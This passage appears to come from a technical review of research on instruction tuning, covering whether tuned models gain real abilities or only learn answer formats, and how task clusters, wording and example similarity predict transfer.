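The base model lost 5 to 12 points on each task, while SampleGen lost 1 point on Social IQa and gained about 4 and 6 on the others. With neutral labels, SampleGen scored higher than the base model on all three. A single run can't establish that SampleGen generalises better, but the result is close to what Bigoulaeva and colleagues said they would expect from a tuned model that does.

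With the Social IQa prompt translated into Scottish Gaelic, every version of the model scored between 33 and 35, at or near chance. This is good evidence that Llama-2 didn't learn to follow Gaelic from the tuning mixture. The result can't show whether tuned and base models solve the task in the same way, because neither solved it.

### Emergent abilities and the argument's history

The argument began with a dispute over whether large models develop reasoning abilities that smaller ones lack. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested 18 models, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks. They ran more than 1,000 experiments comparing base and tuned models with and without examples. When they set aside the effects of examples and instruction tuning, only two of 14 tasks that earlier work had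 classed as emergent still showed a jump. The tasks that tuned models could do without examples overlapped heavily with those that base models could do with examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that tuning lets an instruction trigger in-context learning.

This test is severe because it removes both examples and tuning, the two usual ways of getting a model to attempt the task. Llama-2 scores 0.7 per cent on GSM8K without examples, so it seems to have no ability, but it scores 58 per cent with them.

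Lu and colleagues, and later Bigoulaeva and colleagues, take their results as a reason to worry less about dangerous abilities appearing unexpectedly in large models. The same results can also be a reason to worry more, because if a base model has abilities that only the right examples or tuning reveal, a poor score on an ordinary test is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025, *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*) extend the argument to other kinds of later training, including methods that teach models to write out their reasoning. They accept that base models do more than repeat likely text. For example, when they gave Llama-3 70B the sums "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", it completed "8 + 3" with 12, following the rule of adding one to the correct answer. But they hold that models only extrapolate from training data, and that the prompt determines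 which part of it the models use, through examples in base models and through the instruction in instruction-tuned models.

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Bonial and colleagues cite Bigoulaeva and colleagues' correlation as evidence that tuning "does not significantly alter the ability" of models, which a correlation can't show. They add no new comparison of tuned and base models. They do say it would count against their theory if a model kept applying what it had learned to new problems even when the prompts ruled out any help from training data. That commitment is useful in principle, but testing it requires knowing what the training data contains. They also say that such a result would make their account "incomplete", which leaves room to amend it.

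### Other comparisons of base and tuned models

Research on what tuning changes inside a model gives the argument some independent support. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* reports that tuning failed to add knowledge or skills. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the model learned little beyond how to begin a response and what style to use. When they trained all the weights, it lost some knowledge. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises two studies from 2024 with similar findings. In one, tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, such as those that link sentences. These findings fit the results on Social IQa and GSM8K better than those on SNLI, where Llama-2 gained more than 40 points over the base model with examples.

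Direct comparisons of scores give conflicting results. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested base and tuned versions of open models with up to a trillion parameters. They counted a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without examples, the base version of Llama-3 70B solved 90.8 per cent, about 33 points more than the tuned version. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank to 4 points (95.4 against 91.5). On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base version scored higher in six of eight pairs.

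These results suggest that large base models can often reach the right answer without tuning, but they don't show that base models are better to use. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different word, while the tuned models' attempts were ordinary random samples and may have been less varied. In the MedCalc results, two unrelated base models, Llama-3 3B and SmolLM 3B, have identical scores in six of the seven categories, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

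*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about real-world statistics, found the reverse. In every model family it compared, the tuned model matched or beat its base model, and on several tasks tuning raised the score from zero. As with Llama-2 on GSM8K, some of those zeros may reflect the form of the base model's answers more than a lack of knowledge.

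## Do the gains come from understanding instructions or from learning the answer format?

In small models with little training, learning the answer format accounts for nearly all of the gain on unseen classification tasks. Larger models, and models with more training, score much higher than they would by guessing in the right format, so they must be doing part of the task itself.

The format explanation predicts gains in every cluster. A model that learns to answer briefly with one of the listed options will improve on any unseen task that lists options, whether or not it understands the task. Such a gain outside the training clusters would refute the strong claim that scores improve only within them, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to do a new kind of task.

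### How format alone raises a score

Suppose a base model gives a valid label for only half of a set of three-way NLI items, and 60 per cent of those labels are correct. Its other replies ramble or continue the passage and count as wrong, so it scores 30 per cent, slightly below chance. After tuning on other clusters, it always gives a valid label, and 60 per cent of its labels are still correct. Its score has risen by 30 points, but it is no better at judging inference.

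More generally, let $v$ be the share of replies that are valid and $a$ the accuracy among valid replies, with 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned one. The score is $va$, and the gain splits into two parts:

$$v_1a_1 - v_0a_0 = a_0(v_1 - v_0) + v_1(a_1 - a_0)$$

The first part of the gain comes from learning the answer format, and the second from better answers. This split is rough, because the items to which the base model gives a valid reply may be easier than the rest.

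Learning the answer format can raise a model's score even if the model knows nothing about the task. If it goes from never giving a valid label to always guessing one, its score rises from 0 to the chance level, but format alone can't raise it further. A score well above chance therefore shows that the model can do some of the task, though it may have had that ability before tuning.

### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

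Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 with altered instructions on Super-NaturalInstructions, the benchmark with twelve held-out categories. In one task, the model must choose which of two middle sentences makes a short story implausible. They cut this task's definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For generation tasks, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well on unseen tasks as models with the full definitions.

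In a second experiment, they replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Both experiments left the model some way to identify the task. The prompts with stripped definitions still contained two correct examples, and the prompts with wrong examples still contained the definition. The models could clearly learn from examples, since wrong ones in the test prompts lowered every model's score. The worst affected tasks were mostly analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?".

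The comparison with random guessing is better evidence for the format explanation. The table gives percentages for the unseen classification tasks. The third column is the second divided by the first.

| Model | Valid labels | Right answers | Right among valid replies | Right when forced to give a valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.8 | 47 | – |
| T5, tuned on 1 item per task | 97 | 43.0 | 44 | – |
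| T5, tuned on 10 items per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 46 | 47.1 |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 53 | 51.3 |
| Guessing a valid label | 100 | 42.6 | 43 | 42.6 |

Training on a single item per task raised T5's score by 30 points. By the formula above, learning the answer format contributed about 33 points and answer quality about −3, so the tuned model did no better than guessing. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52 per cent, which is 9 points above guessing, and learning the format can't account for those 9 points.

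Much of T0's apparent failure to generalise to these tasks came from not answering in the expected format. When it could write anything, it scored below guessing because a third of its replies weren't valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the valid labels, its score rose 17 points and overtook the tuned T5's. Its overall score on the benchmark rose from 32.3 to 40.7.

Kung and Peng also tried LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta. It scored 59.2 per cent on classification after training with full definitions and 56.6 per cent with stripped ones. Both scores are at least 14 points above guessing, so the model was using more than the answer format. The small difference between the scores suggests that the labels and one solved example gave it most of the information it needed.

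Definitions mattered more for generation than for classification in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on a broad set of instructions but not on this benchmark. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score by 9.6 points on generation and 3.4 on classification. This makes sense because a model can infer a lot about a classification task from a list of labels, which a generation task doesn't have.

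### What models use in a definition

Yin, Vig and colleagues (*Did You Read the Instructions?*, 2023) used the same benchmark and sorted the contents of definitions into eight kinds, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what each label means. They removed one or more kinds at a time and retrained the models. Every prompt also had two solved examples. They tested the models on 76 tasks set aside from the training pool, so many of these probably had related tasks in training.

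The table gives ROUGE-L scores on classification tasks.

| What the definition contained | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Everything except label information | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Everything except input descriptions | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Everything | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Only the labels and the task's category, domain and type of reasoning | 59.3 | 73.4 |
| (Random choice of a valid label) | 53.4 | 53.4 |

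Without label information, both models did little better than choosing labels at random. Yin and colleagues conclude that input descriptions are unnecessary, but without them the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on classification, while the smaller model improved. They also say that larger models make more use of the details in a definition, which is hard to explain if tuning teaches only a format.

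Their separate results for removing the list of labels and removing the explanations of those labels are more informative. Removing the list made no difference when the labels had appeared in training, but lowered scores by 16 points when they hadn't, as we would expect if the models had learned the answer format. Removing the explanations lowered scores by 13 points on tasks with familiar labels and 6 points on tasks with unfamiliar ones. The models were therefore using the explanations, whereas a model that had only learned to reply "yes" or "no" would not benefit from being told what "yes" means in a particular task.

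Yin and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that deletes phrases from a definition as long as the score doesn't fall. It removed 59 per cent of the text for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose score on fresh items rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The shortened definitions were often ungrammatical. But the algorithm tested each cut on 100 items with known answers from the task, so some of the improvement came from searching for a prompt that happened to work. The deleted text may still have been useful.

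### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar words

If a model understands an instruction, another wording with the same meaning should work about as well. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this by comparing 319 new instructions, written by 36 graduate students in language processing, with instructions from the models' training data. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 14 tasks from BIG-Bench.

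| Model | Wording from training | New wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The average drop in this table is 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues report larger drops in their text, over 5 points on average and 6.9 for the largest Flan-T5, but these figures don't match their detailed results. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, but both versions of Alpaca lost 14 to 16 points on tasks with several possible labels.

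The revised version of *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* adds generation tasks. With new wording, the smaller Flan-T5's ROUGE-2 score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 41.5 to 32.3, even though that summarisation dataset was in its training mixture. So a model can fail to generalise even within the task clusters and datasets it was trained on. Solved examples in the prompt helped slightly on average, but the benefit depended on which examples the researchers chose.

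Sun and colleagues also found that a wrong but familiar instruction worked better than a correct but unfamiliar one, on average over seven BIG-Bench datasets. In one task, Flan-T5 had to identify the language of a sentence, but the wrong instruction was to name the category that four words belong to. The wrong instructions had the same answer format as the real task, which supports the format explanation. The model may infer what kind of answer to give from the familiar wording, and the rest of the task from the item itself.

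#### A problem with the models or with the scoring?

Later research suggests that scoring methods cause much of this apparent sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven newer instruction-tuned models twelve wordings of each prompt. When they scored Gemma-2, an open Google model, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its scores on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation was half a point.

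However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of answers from six benchmarks, 27 per cent of questions got a right answer under some wordings and a wrong one under others. Hua and colleagues didn't compare wording used in training with new wording, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss in the table above is real.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction. The study shows the effect of training on one wording, though not of instruction tuning on a mixture. The standard deviation across new wordings fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. The 8-billion-parameter model was already much less sensitive, and its change was too small to distinguish from zero.

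On a second task, about product searches, fine-tuning appeared to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive when it wrote its answers freely. The increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead. Over 99.8 per cent of the free answers were valid labels, so counting invalid answers would not have revealed this discrepancy.

### Training on one narrow task

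Tuning can also change how a model responds to requests unlike its training data. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from their titles, and then gave them a wide range of ordinary requests. They compared the responses with those of a model tuned on 1,030 varied instructions, using another language model to choose the better response in each pair, with a correction for length.

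The table gives the percentage of comparisons won. A score of 50 would mean that the two models were equally good.

| Training data | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Varied responses, without the instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
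| None, but three hand-written rules | 24.4 | – |

Llama-2 trained only on poems won almost ten times as often as its base model. When asked how US states got their names, the models trained on poems, recipes, maths or code mostly gave relevant prose answers. Training on one narrow task therefore made models respond more usefully to tasks from other clusters. The strong claim, that models generalise only within their training clusters, does not hold for how they respond.

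The results don't show that the models became more competent at those tasks. The judge compared whole responses, and a readable response can beat a poor one without being accurate. For example, one answer about the states says that Arizona is named after the "Arizona River", which doesn't exist.

The last row of the table is the best reason for caution. Its three rules adjust the base model's word probabilities as it writes. One makes stopping more likely as the response gets longer, one discourages repetition, and one raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular words. The rules contain no knowledge of poems, recipes or state names, yet Llama-2 did as well with them as with the best narrow training, so a gain of this size evidently doesn't require learning any task.

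Hewitt and colleagues also found that base models already connected instructions with suitable responses. Before tuning, Llama-2 assigned the right response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in 80 per cent of cases, slightly more often than after tuning. Recipes and similar texts were probably common in the pretraining data, so the model had already been trained on this kind of text, even though the tuning data contained no requests for recipes.

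The chess-trained models were the exception, answering almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because games start with so few different moves. Class labels are just as predictable, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues' models wrote labels instead of summaries after training on a single classification dataset. Models trained on a narrow task can therefore carry over either a general way of responding or a fixed type of output to other tasks.

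### The same task in four formats

The most direct test of format is to keep the question and the right answer fixed and change only how the model has to write the answer. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with four formats, including a plain answer, a bare piece of text and a JSON field. Changing the format moved an untrained model's accuracy by up to 70 points on ARC-Challenge, and by 22.5 points on average over six tasks.

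They then trained Qwen3.5 and Mistral models on one task in one format at a time and tested them in all four formats. In the clearest cases, training on RTE in the bare-text format raised accuracy in that format by 41 to 46 points but made almost no difference in the other three. Training on QNLI in bare text had a similar effect in every set of runs. Such extreme cases were a minority. Accuracy in the trained format rose by at least 10 points in 70 cases, and less than a fifth of the gain carried over to the other formats in 20 of them.

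Gan and colleagues interpret this as a skill tied to the format in which the models learned it. But the models may already have been good at RTE in the other formats before training, leaving little to gain there. In that case, training on RTE taught them to write their answers as bare text and hardly changed their ability to judge inference. Either way, a 40-point gain on an NLI dataset isn't by itself evidence of a 40-point improvement at inference.

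Limiting the length of answers can reverse a result. When Gan and colleagues cut off answers to GSM8K questions at 192 tokens, the untuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1 per cent and a tuned version scored 14 per cent. With a limit of 768 tokens, the untuned model had room to finish its reasoning and scored 24 per cent, while the tuned version scored 14.5 per cent.

The choice of answer checker can have a similar effect. Munjal and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points on 500 mathematics problems when one automatic checker graded the answers, but by only 0.8 points with another. The first checker was stricter about how the model wrote its formulas.

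### Which cluster results need a format control

This problem affects T0's gains on NLI the least. Sanh and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the untuned model couldn't lose points by giving an invalid reply. The rise from 52 to 81 per cent on RTE is also far too large to come from guessing. Tuning may still have corrected a bias towards one label regardless of the text. Comparing how often each model chose each label would help to check this.

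FLAN's NLI gain needs a test in an unfamiliar answer format, since training without instructions also raised its NLI scores.

The results of Bigoulaeva and colleagues need a control most, because their models answered freely. Their largest gain on NLI came between the generation-only mixture and the one with every cluster except NLI. Part of that gain may come from learning to pick a listed option, and BERTScore can't count an answer that the model never clearly gives. Restricting every model, including the base model, to the valid labels would show how much of the gain remains. Without NLI training, Llama-2 13B was 18 points above chance on matched MNLI, so guessing in the right format can't account for the whole score. But as in the worked example, the base model may have had much of that ability already.

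Format could also distort the comparison between related and unrelated tasks in the opposite direction, by hiding transfer between related tasks. QNLI and MNLI have different labels, so if some of what a model learns is specific to the format, training on one may help little with the other even when both need the same skill. The small and inconsistent benefit of adding a related NLI task may therefore understate how much skill transfers within the cluster. Training on QNLI with MNLI's labels and wording wherever they fit, then testing on MNLI, would help separate skill transfer from the effect of format.

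## Are task clusters the right way to predict transfer?

Task clusters predict transfer only roughly. They work best when the tasks in a cluster use the same answer format and the same kind of text, and they often fail when the tasks have little in common beyond the cluster's label. Measuring the effect of one task on another predicts transfer better, but it takes dozens of training runs, and the measurements may hold for only one collection of texts.

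In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) kept the target tasks fixed and compared training on tasks from the same category with training on tasks from other categories. They sorted 160 datasets by hand into classification, question answering, text generation and other tasks. They trained BART-Base, a model with 139 million parameters, on some of the tasks, then fine-tuned it on a few examples of each target task (16 per label for classification, 32 for other tasks). The baseline is BART-Base fine-tuned on the same examples without the earlier training. None of the results are zero-shot, because both models are fine-tuned on examples of the target task.

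Ye and colleagues report the average relative gain over this baseline. If the earlier training raises one target from 50 to 70 (up 40 per cent) and lowers another from 40 to 30 (down 25 per cent), the average gain is 7.5 per cent. This measure can combine tasks with different metrics, but a target with a low baseline can dominate the average.

They used ordinary training on all the tasks together and three meta-learning methods, which train a model to adapt quickly to a new task.

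| Training tasks | Target tasks | Gain, ordinary training (%) | Range over all four methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 classification | 10 classification | 11.7 | 9.4 to 13.4 |
| 23 classification, 22 other | 10 classification | 11.8 | 9.7 to 14.3 |
| 45 other | 10 classification | 11.9 | 9.3 to 14.1 |
| 57 classification, no NLI | 8 NLI | 16.9 | 12.3 to 16.9 |
| 61 classification, no paraphrase | 4 paraphrase | 18.2 | 17.9 to 21.6 |

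The first three rows have the same ten target tasks. Replacing all 45 classification tasks with non-classification tasks changed the gain by less than 1 point under every method. The category "classification" did not predict transfer here, and it predicted little in the MetaICL experiments. Ye and colleagues call their grouping by format and goal "flawed" and describe it as a starting point.

The gains on NLI and paraphrase are further evidence against the strong claim, but neither row has a comparison with training inside the cluster. Both training sets seem to come from the same 65 classification tasks. If so, the training set for the NLI row includes all four paraphrase datasets, and the training set for the paraphrase row includes all eight NLI datasets.

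Four targets also appear in an experiment with 120 randomly chosen training tasks, which allows a partial comparison. With ordinary training, QNLI gained 15.9 per cent from the random tasks and 10.9 per cent from classification tasks without NLI. RACE, a set of school reading exercises, gained 26.7 per cent from the random tasks and 7.3 per cent when training had no multiple-choice questions. Science questions from ARC gained less from the random tasks, 1.3 per cent against 6.5 per cent. The random set was two to four times as large as the others, so where it produced larger gains, the reason may be its size rather than its mix of categories.

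Giving the model a few examples of each target task probably also made task categories matter less, as the solved examples in the prompt did for question answering in MetaICL.

Performance on some tasks fell after the earlier training, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and splitting a web domain name into words. BART learned in pretraining to repair damaged text, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the training that followed overwrote some of this ability. How closely a target task resembles pretraining, which a list of clusters doesn't show, may therefore help to predict transfer. FLAN's results on text-completion tasks also fit this idea.

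### Two datasets in one category

If clusters were the right unit, tuning on two datasets from the same cluster should have similar effects on other tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time and tested each model on all the datasets. They trained only a small set of added weights, and used a larger Llama model to judge whether the answers were right.

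These are some of their results, in per cent. Flipkart is a set of reviews from an Indian online shop, and IMDB is a set of film reviews.

| Trained on | MNLI (English) | PAWS | Flipkart | IMDB | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8 | 46.3 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 9.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 83.5 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 33.2 | 70.1 | 12.1 | 46.8 | 8.6 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 38.4 | 55.5 | 40.0 | 69.1 | 13.0 |
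| Flipkart (sentiment) | 36.3 | 55.6 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 14.6 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 34.7 | 55.4 | 85.6 | 91.5 | 12.8 |
| Toxic language | 33.7 | 56.4 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 12.7 |
| Program code | 34.1 | 45.7 | 70.9 | 51.2 | 19.2 |
| Arithmetic | 35.1 | 44.6 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 13.4 |

Krishna and colleagues put MNLI and PAWS in the same NLI category, but training on PAWS left accuracy on MNLI at chance. Training on Amazon reviews raised it by almost 5 points. Transfer between sentiment datasets was also inconsistent. Training on film reviews raised accuracy on Flipkart by 22 points, but training on Amazon's product reviews lowered it by 24.

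Much of this apparent transfer reflects which answer a model tends to give. On PAWS, the models trained on arithmetic and on maths word problems both scored 44.55, and the model trained on Amazon reviews scored 55.45. The two scores add up to 100, so the first two models probably gave one answer to every item and the third gave the other. If so, the model trained on MNLI, with its apparent 11-point gain on PAWS, scored only about 2 points higher than a model that always gives the more common answer.

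The same caution applies to Flipkart, where 81 per cent of reviews are positive and 5 per cent are neutral. A model that labels every review positive would score 81. The model trained on MNLI, which scored 5.9, may have labelled nearly every review neutral.

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of label proportions by making half of the Flipkart training reviews negative. The task and answer format stayed the same, but accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.2 to 57.8. They suggest that the model learned to treat long reviews as negative, because Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones. Both versions of the dataset belong to the same task cluster, so cluster membership can't predict this 19-point difference.

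They also report that the balanced version helped more with detecting toxic language, scoring 50.1 against 39.1 for the original version. But their main results list the original version at 49.1, which would leave almost no difference.

Answer length may explain why training on code raised GSM8K scores by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic raised them by only 3.6. The arithmetic answers are short, whereas solutions to word problems and programming tasks are long. A model that has learned to give the result immediately has less text in which to work through a word problem. This explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the length of the answers while keeping the arithmetic the same.

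In another check, a model trained on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels did about as well on other tasks as one trained with the correct labels. This would fit the idea that the labels matter less than the form of the data. But the model trained with correct labels scored only 15.9 on Flipkart and 3.3 on GSM8K in this check, far below its scores in the table, so something else about the set-up must have changed.

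These results show how much datasets within a category can differ, but they probably exaggerate how much the differences matter in a broad training mixture. A model trained on many label sets would be less likely to learn a habit such as answering every question with a star rating.

*DataProphet* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) reported similarly irregular transfer in models that handle images and text. The researchers took two datasets from each of seven task families, such as reading text in images, interpreting charts and judging spatial relations. They tuned InternVL3-2B, an open model, on 20,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Training on ScreenQA, which asks about text in screenshots, raised scores on the two chart datasets by about 6 per cent and on the two spatial datasets by 8 and 13 per cent, although charts seem closer to screenshots than spatial tasks do.

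Qi and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the dataset rather than its category, but their comparison partly reflects how they measured gains. They divided each gain by the target's starting score, so a 5-point gain counts as 12.5 per cent from a starting score of 40 but only 6.25 per cent from 80. After training on all 14 datasets, the model scored 84 on ChartQA and 38 on Open-Spatial, one of the spatial datasets, so the spatial tasks probably started much lower too. Comparing several training datasets on one target is fairer because the starting score is the same.

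### Similarity between single examples

An alternative is to compare individual examples instead of task categories. He, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Right Time Matters* that people invented tasks and a model receives only tokens, so two examples from different tasks may be more similar than two from the same task. They tuned Llama-2 7B on collections that include Super-NaturalInstructions, T0's training data and Flan-mini, a smaller version of a later FLAN collection.

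Generalisation appeared very early in training. On unseen tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, ROUGE and exact-match scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within ten training steps, or 160 examples. The loss on unseen tasks from all three collections reached its lowest point within 50 steps. So few examples can hardly teach many new skills. The early jump looks much like the one Kung and Peng found after training on a single item per task, and that jump came from learning the answer format.

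To measure similarity, He and colleagues joined each instruction to its answer and used a small language model to turn the result into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training example's score combined its average similarity to all the test examples with its similarity to the nearest one.

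They then trained on the same examples in different orders. The loss on unseen tasks fell fastest and furthest when the most similar examples came first. Putting the least similar first made it fall more slowly than a random order did. A refined method went through the test examples in rounds and picked the nearest unused training example for each. This gave the same ranking of orders on Flan-mini and on two collections of general conversations without task labels.

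The order of the training examples could matter for a reason other than similarity. He and colleagues used a learning rate that falls during training, so early examples changed the weights more than late ones. Putting similar examples first therefore also gave them more influence.

A further experiment partly avoids this problem. It trained one model only on the least similar examples and another on dissimilar examples first and similar ones later. Their loss curves matched until about step 950, when the second model reached the similar examples and its loss fell further, so similar examples still helped when they came late in training.

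To test whether tasks are a useful unit, He and colleagues compared two versions of the similar-first order. One kept each task's examples together and ordered the tasks by their average embedding, and the other ordered every example separately. The second version gave a lower loss, but this may be because its training steps were more varied. Each step used 16 examples and each task had up to 20, so a step in the first version often contained only one task.

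The design also can't show that similarity matters more than clusters. He and colleagues split Flan-mini's tasks at random, with 1,600 for training and 225 for testing, so most test tasks probably had related tasks in training, and the nearest training example would often come from one of them. The embeddings also included the answers, so two examples could count as similar partly because both end in "yes" or in a numbered option.

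The evidence is also narrow. He and colleagues ran few experiments, on one model, and measured loss instead of accuracy. Each unseen task had at most five test examples, and a sudden drop in loss on one task disappeared when they drew a different set of five. Their conclusion that generalisation is "similarity-based" reasonably describes the averages, but we can infer little from it about any particular pair of tasks.

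### Do models form clusters of their own?

Models seem to group instructions by task internally, but we can't tell from this which tasks will help each other. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2025) studied hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

The first experiments used a fully controlled artificial language. Each task was a table pairing input symbols with output symbols, and each instruction was a string of symbols that followed a simple pattern. There were 50 tasks, with an average of 152 instructions each. Many tasks shared inputs, so a model had to work out the task from the instruction to give the right output.

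Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer model from scratch and applied a standard clustering method to its hidden states, without using task labels. The clusters matched the tasks more closely as training went on. Items with very different instructions for the same task ended up in the same cluster. The model also separated pairs of instructions that differed by one word but belonged to different tasks, so it wasn't just grouping similar wording.

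Accuracy stayed near zero for the first few passes through the data, even as the loss fell, and then rose sharply. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model learned to identify the task before it learned to solve it. For instructions that the model hadn't seen, the training items with the nearest hidden states increasingly came from the right task. Copying the outputs of those items gave high accuracy.

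They also tested five open language models on 16 real tasks in three categories: knowledge, grammar and translation. They used F1 to measure how well the clusters matched these categories, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Match with the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 13B | No | 0.95 |
| GPT-J 6B | No | 0.89 |
| GPT-J 6B, tuned | Yes | 0.91 |
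| Llama-2 7B, tuned | Yes | 0.92 |

Tuning made little difference to how GPT-J groups instructions, and GPT-J is the only model here compared with and without tuning. Base models evidently already group instructions by broad kind of task, as we would expect if pretraining supplies much of the ability that tuning brings out.

This is a weaker test than the artificial one. The three categories are very different, and wording alone may be enough to set a translation instruction apart. Wu and Varshney report only the best layer of each model. They also did not test new tasks, since their artificial model was trained on every input and output of every task and only the instructions were new. A model's hidden states could form clear clusters even if training on one task did not improve its performance on a neighbouring one.

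### Measured effects against similarity

Siboni and Rostami compared similarity with measured transfer, using their linear equation in which each question type $S$ has an effect $\beta_{S \to T}$ on the target $T$.

On Qwen3-32B, adding definitions to a mixture raised multi-hop accuracy by about 5.1 points, or 5.3 points relative to an average type. Adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points, or 1.2 points relative to an average type.

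The equation also gives a rule for choosing a mixture. Start with all seven types other than the target and drop every type whose unadjusted coefficient is negative. If $D$ is the set of dropped types, the predicted change in accuracy is

$$\widehat{\Delta}_T = -\sum_{S \in D} \beta_{S \to T}$$

Dropping a type with a coefficient of −10 should raise accuracy by 10 points. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, the rule dropped critiques of methods and two multiple-choice types. The predicted gain was 9.9 points, almost all from removing critiques, and the actual gain was 11.9.

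Siboni and Rostami recorded such predictions before the test runs, which makes the results more convincing than a fit to existing data. Across eight combinations of model, target and text collection, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change. Two predicted gains were in fact small losses, both on causal explanations, and neither loss was clearly different from zero.

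They then compared the equation's mixture with one that kept the same number of types but picked those whose average embedding was closest to the target's. They also compared it with a mixture of the types that had given the highest target accuracy when trained on alone. Each figure is the number of points by which the equation's mixture led, from one run per mixture.

| Model | Target | Lead over all seven types | Lead over similarity | Lead over best single types |
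|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Causal explanations | +1.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Multi-hop questions | +13.2 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critiques | +8.6 | +8.1 | +0.6 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | Causal explanations | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | Multi-hop questions | +17.2 | +9.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | Critiques | +7.8 | +7.5 | +0.1 |

Similarity did worse than the equation on multi-hop questions and critiques but about as well on causal explanations. The simpler method based on single types nearly matched the equation throughout. The advantage over similarity therefore comes mainly from measuring effects, and the equation adds little.

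Selecting training data by similarity led to two mistakes. When critiques were the target, it selected multi-hop questions, which do the most harm to critiques. When multi-hop questions were the target on Mistral, it excluded the harmful type but also left out definitions, the most helpful one. A similarity score can't reveal either mistake, because it has no negative values to represent harm and is the same in both directions.

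The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of measured effects. Siboni and Rostami estimated these effects from accuracy on the same test questions they later used to score the chosen mixtures, whereas the similarity method never used those scores. With about 2,000 questions per target, this bias is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 to 10 points, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues. Similarity may be good enough to discard distant data but too crude to choose among nearby data. In a collection of 1,600 tasks, it can separate reading exercises from programming problems. Different types of question about the same papers are all fairly similar, and their remaining differences may not determine whether training helps.

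#### Adding difficulty and variety

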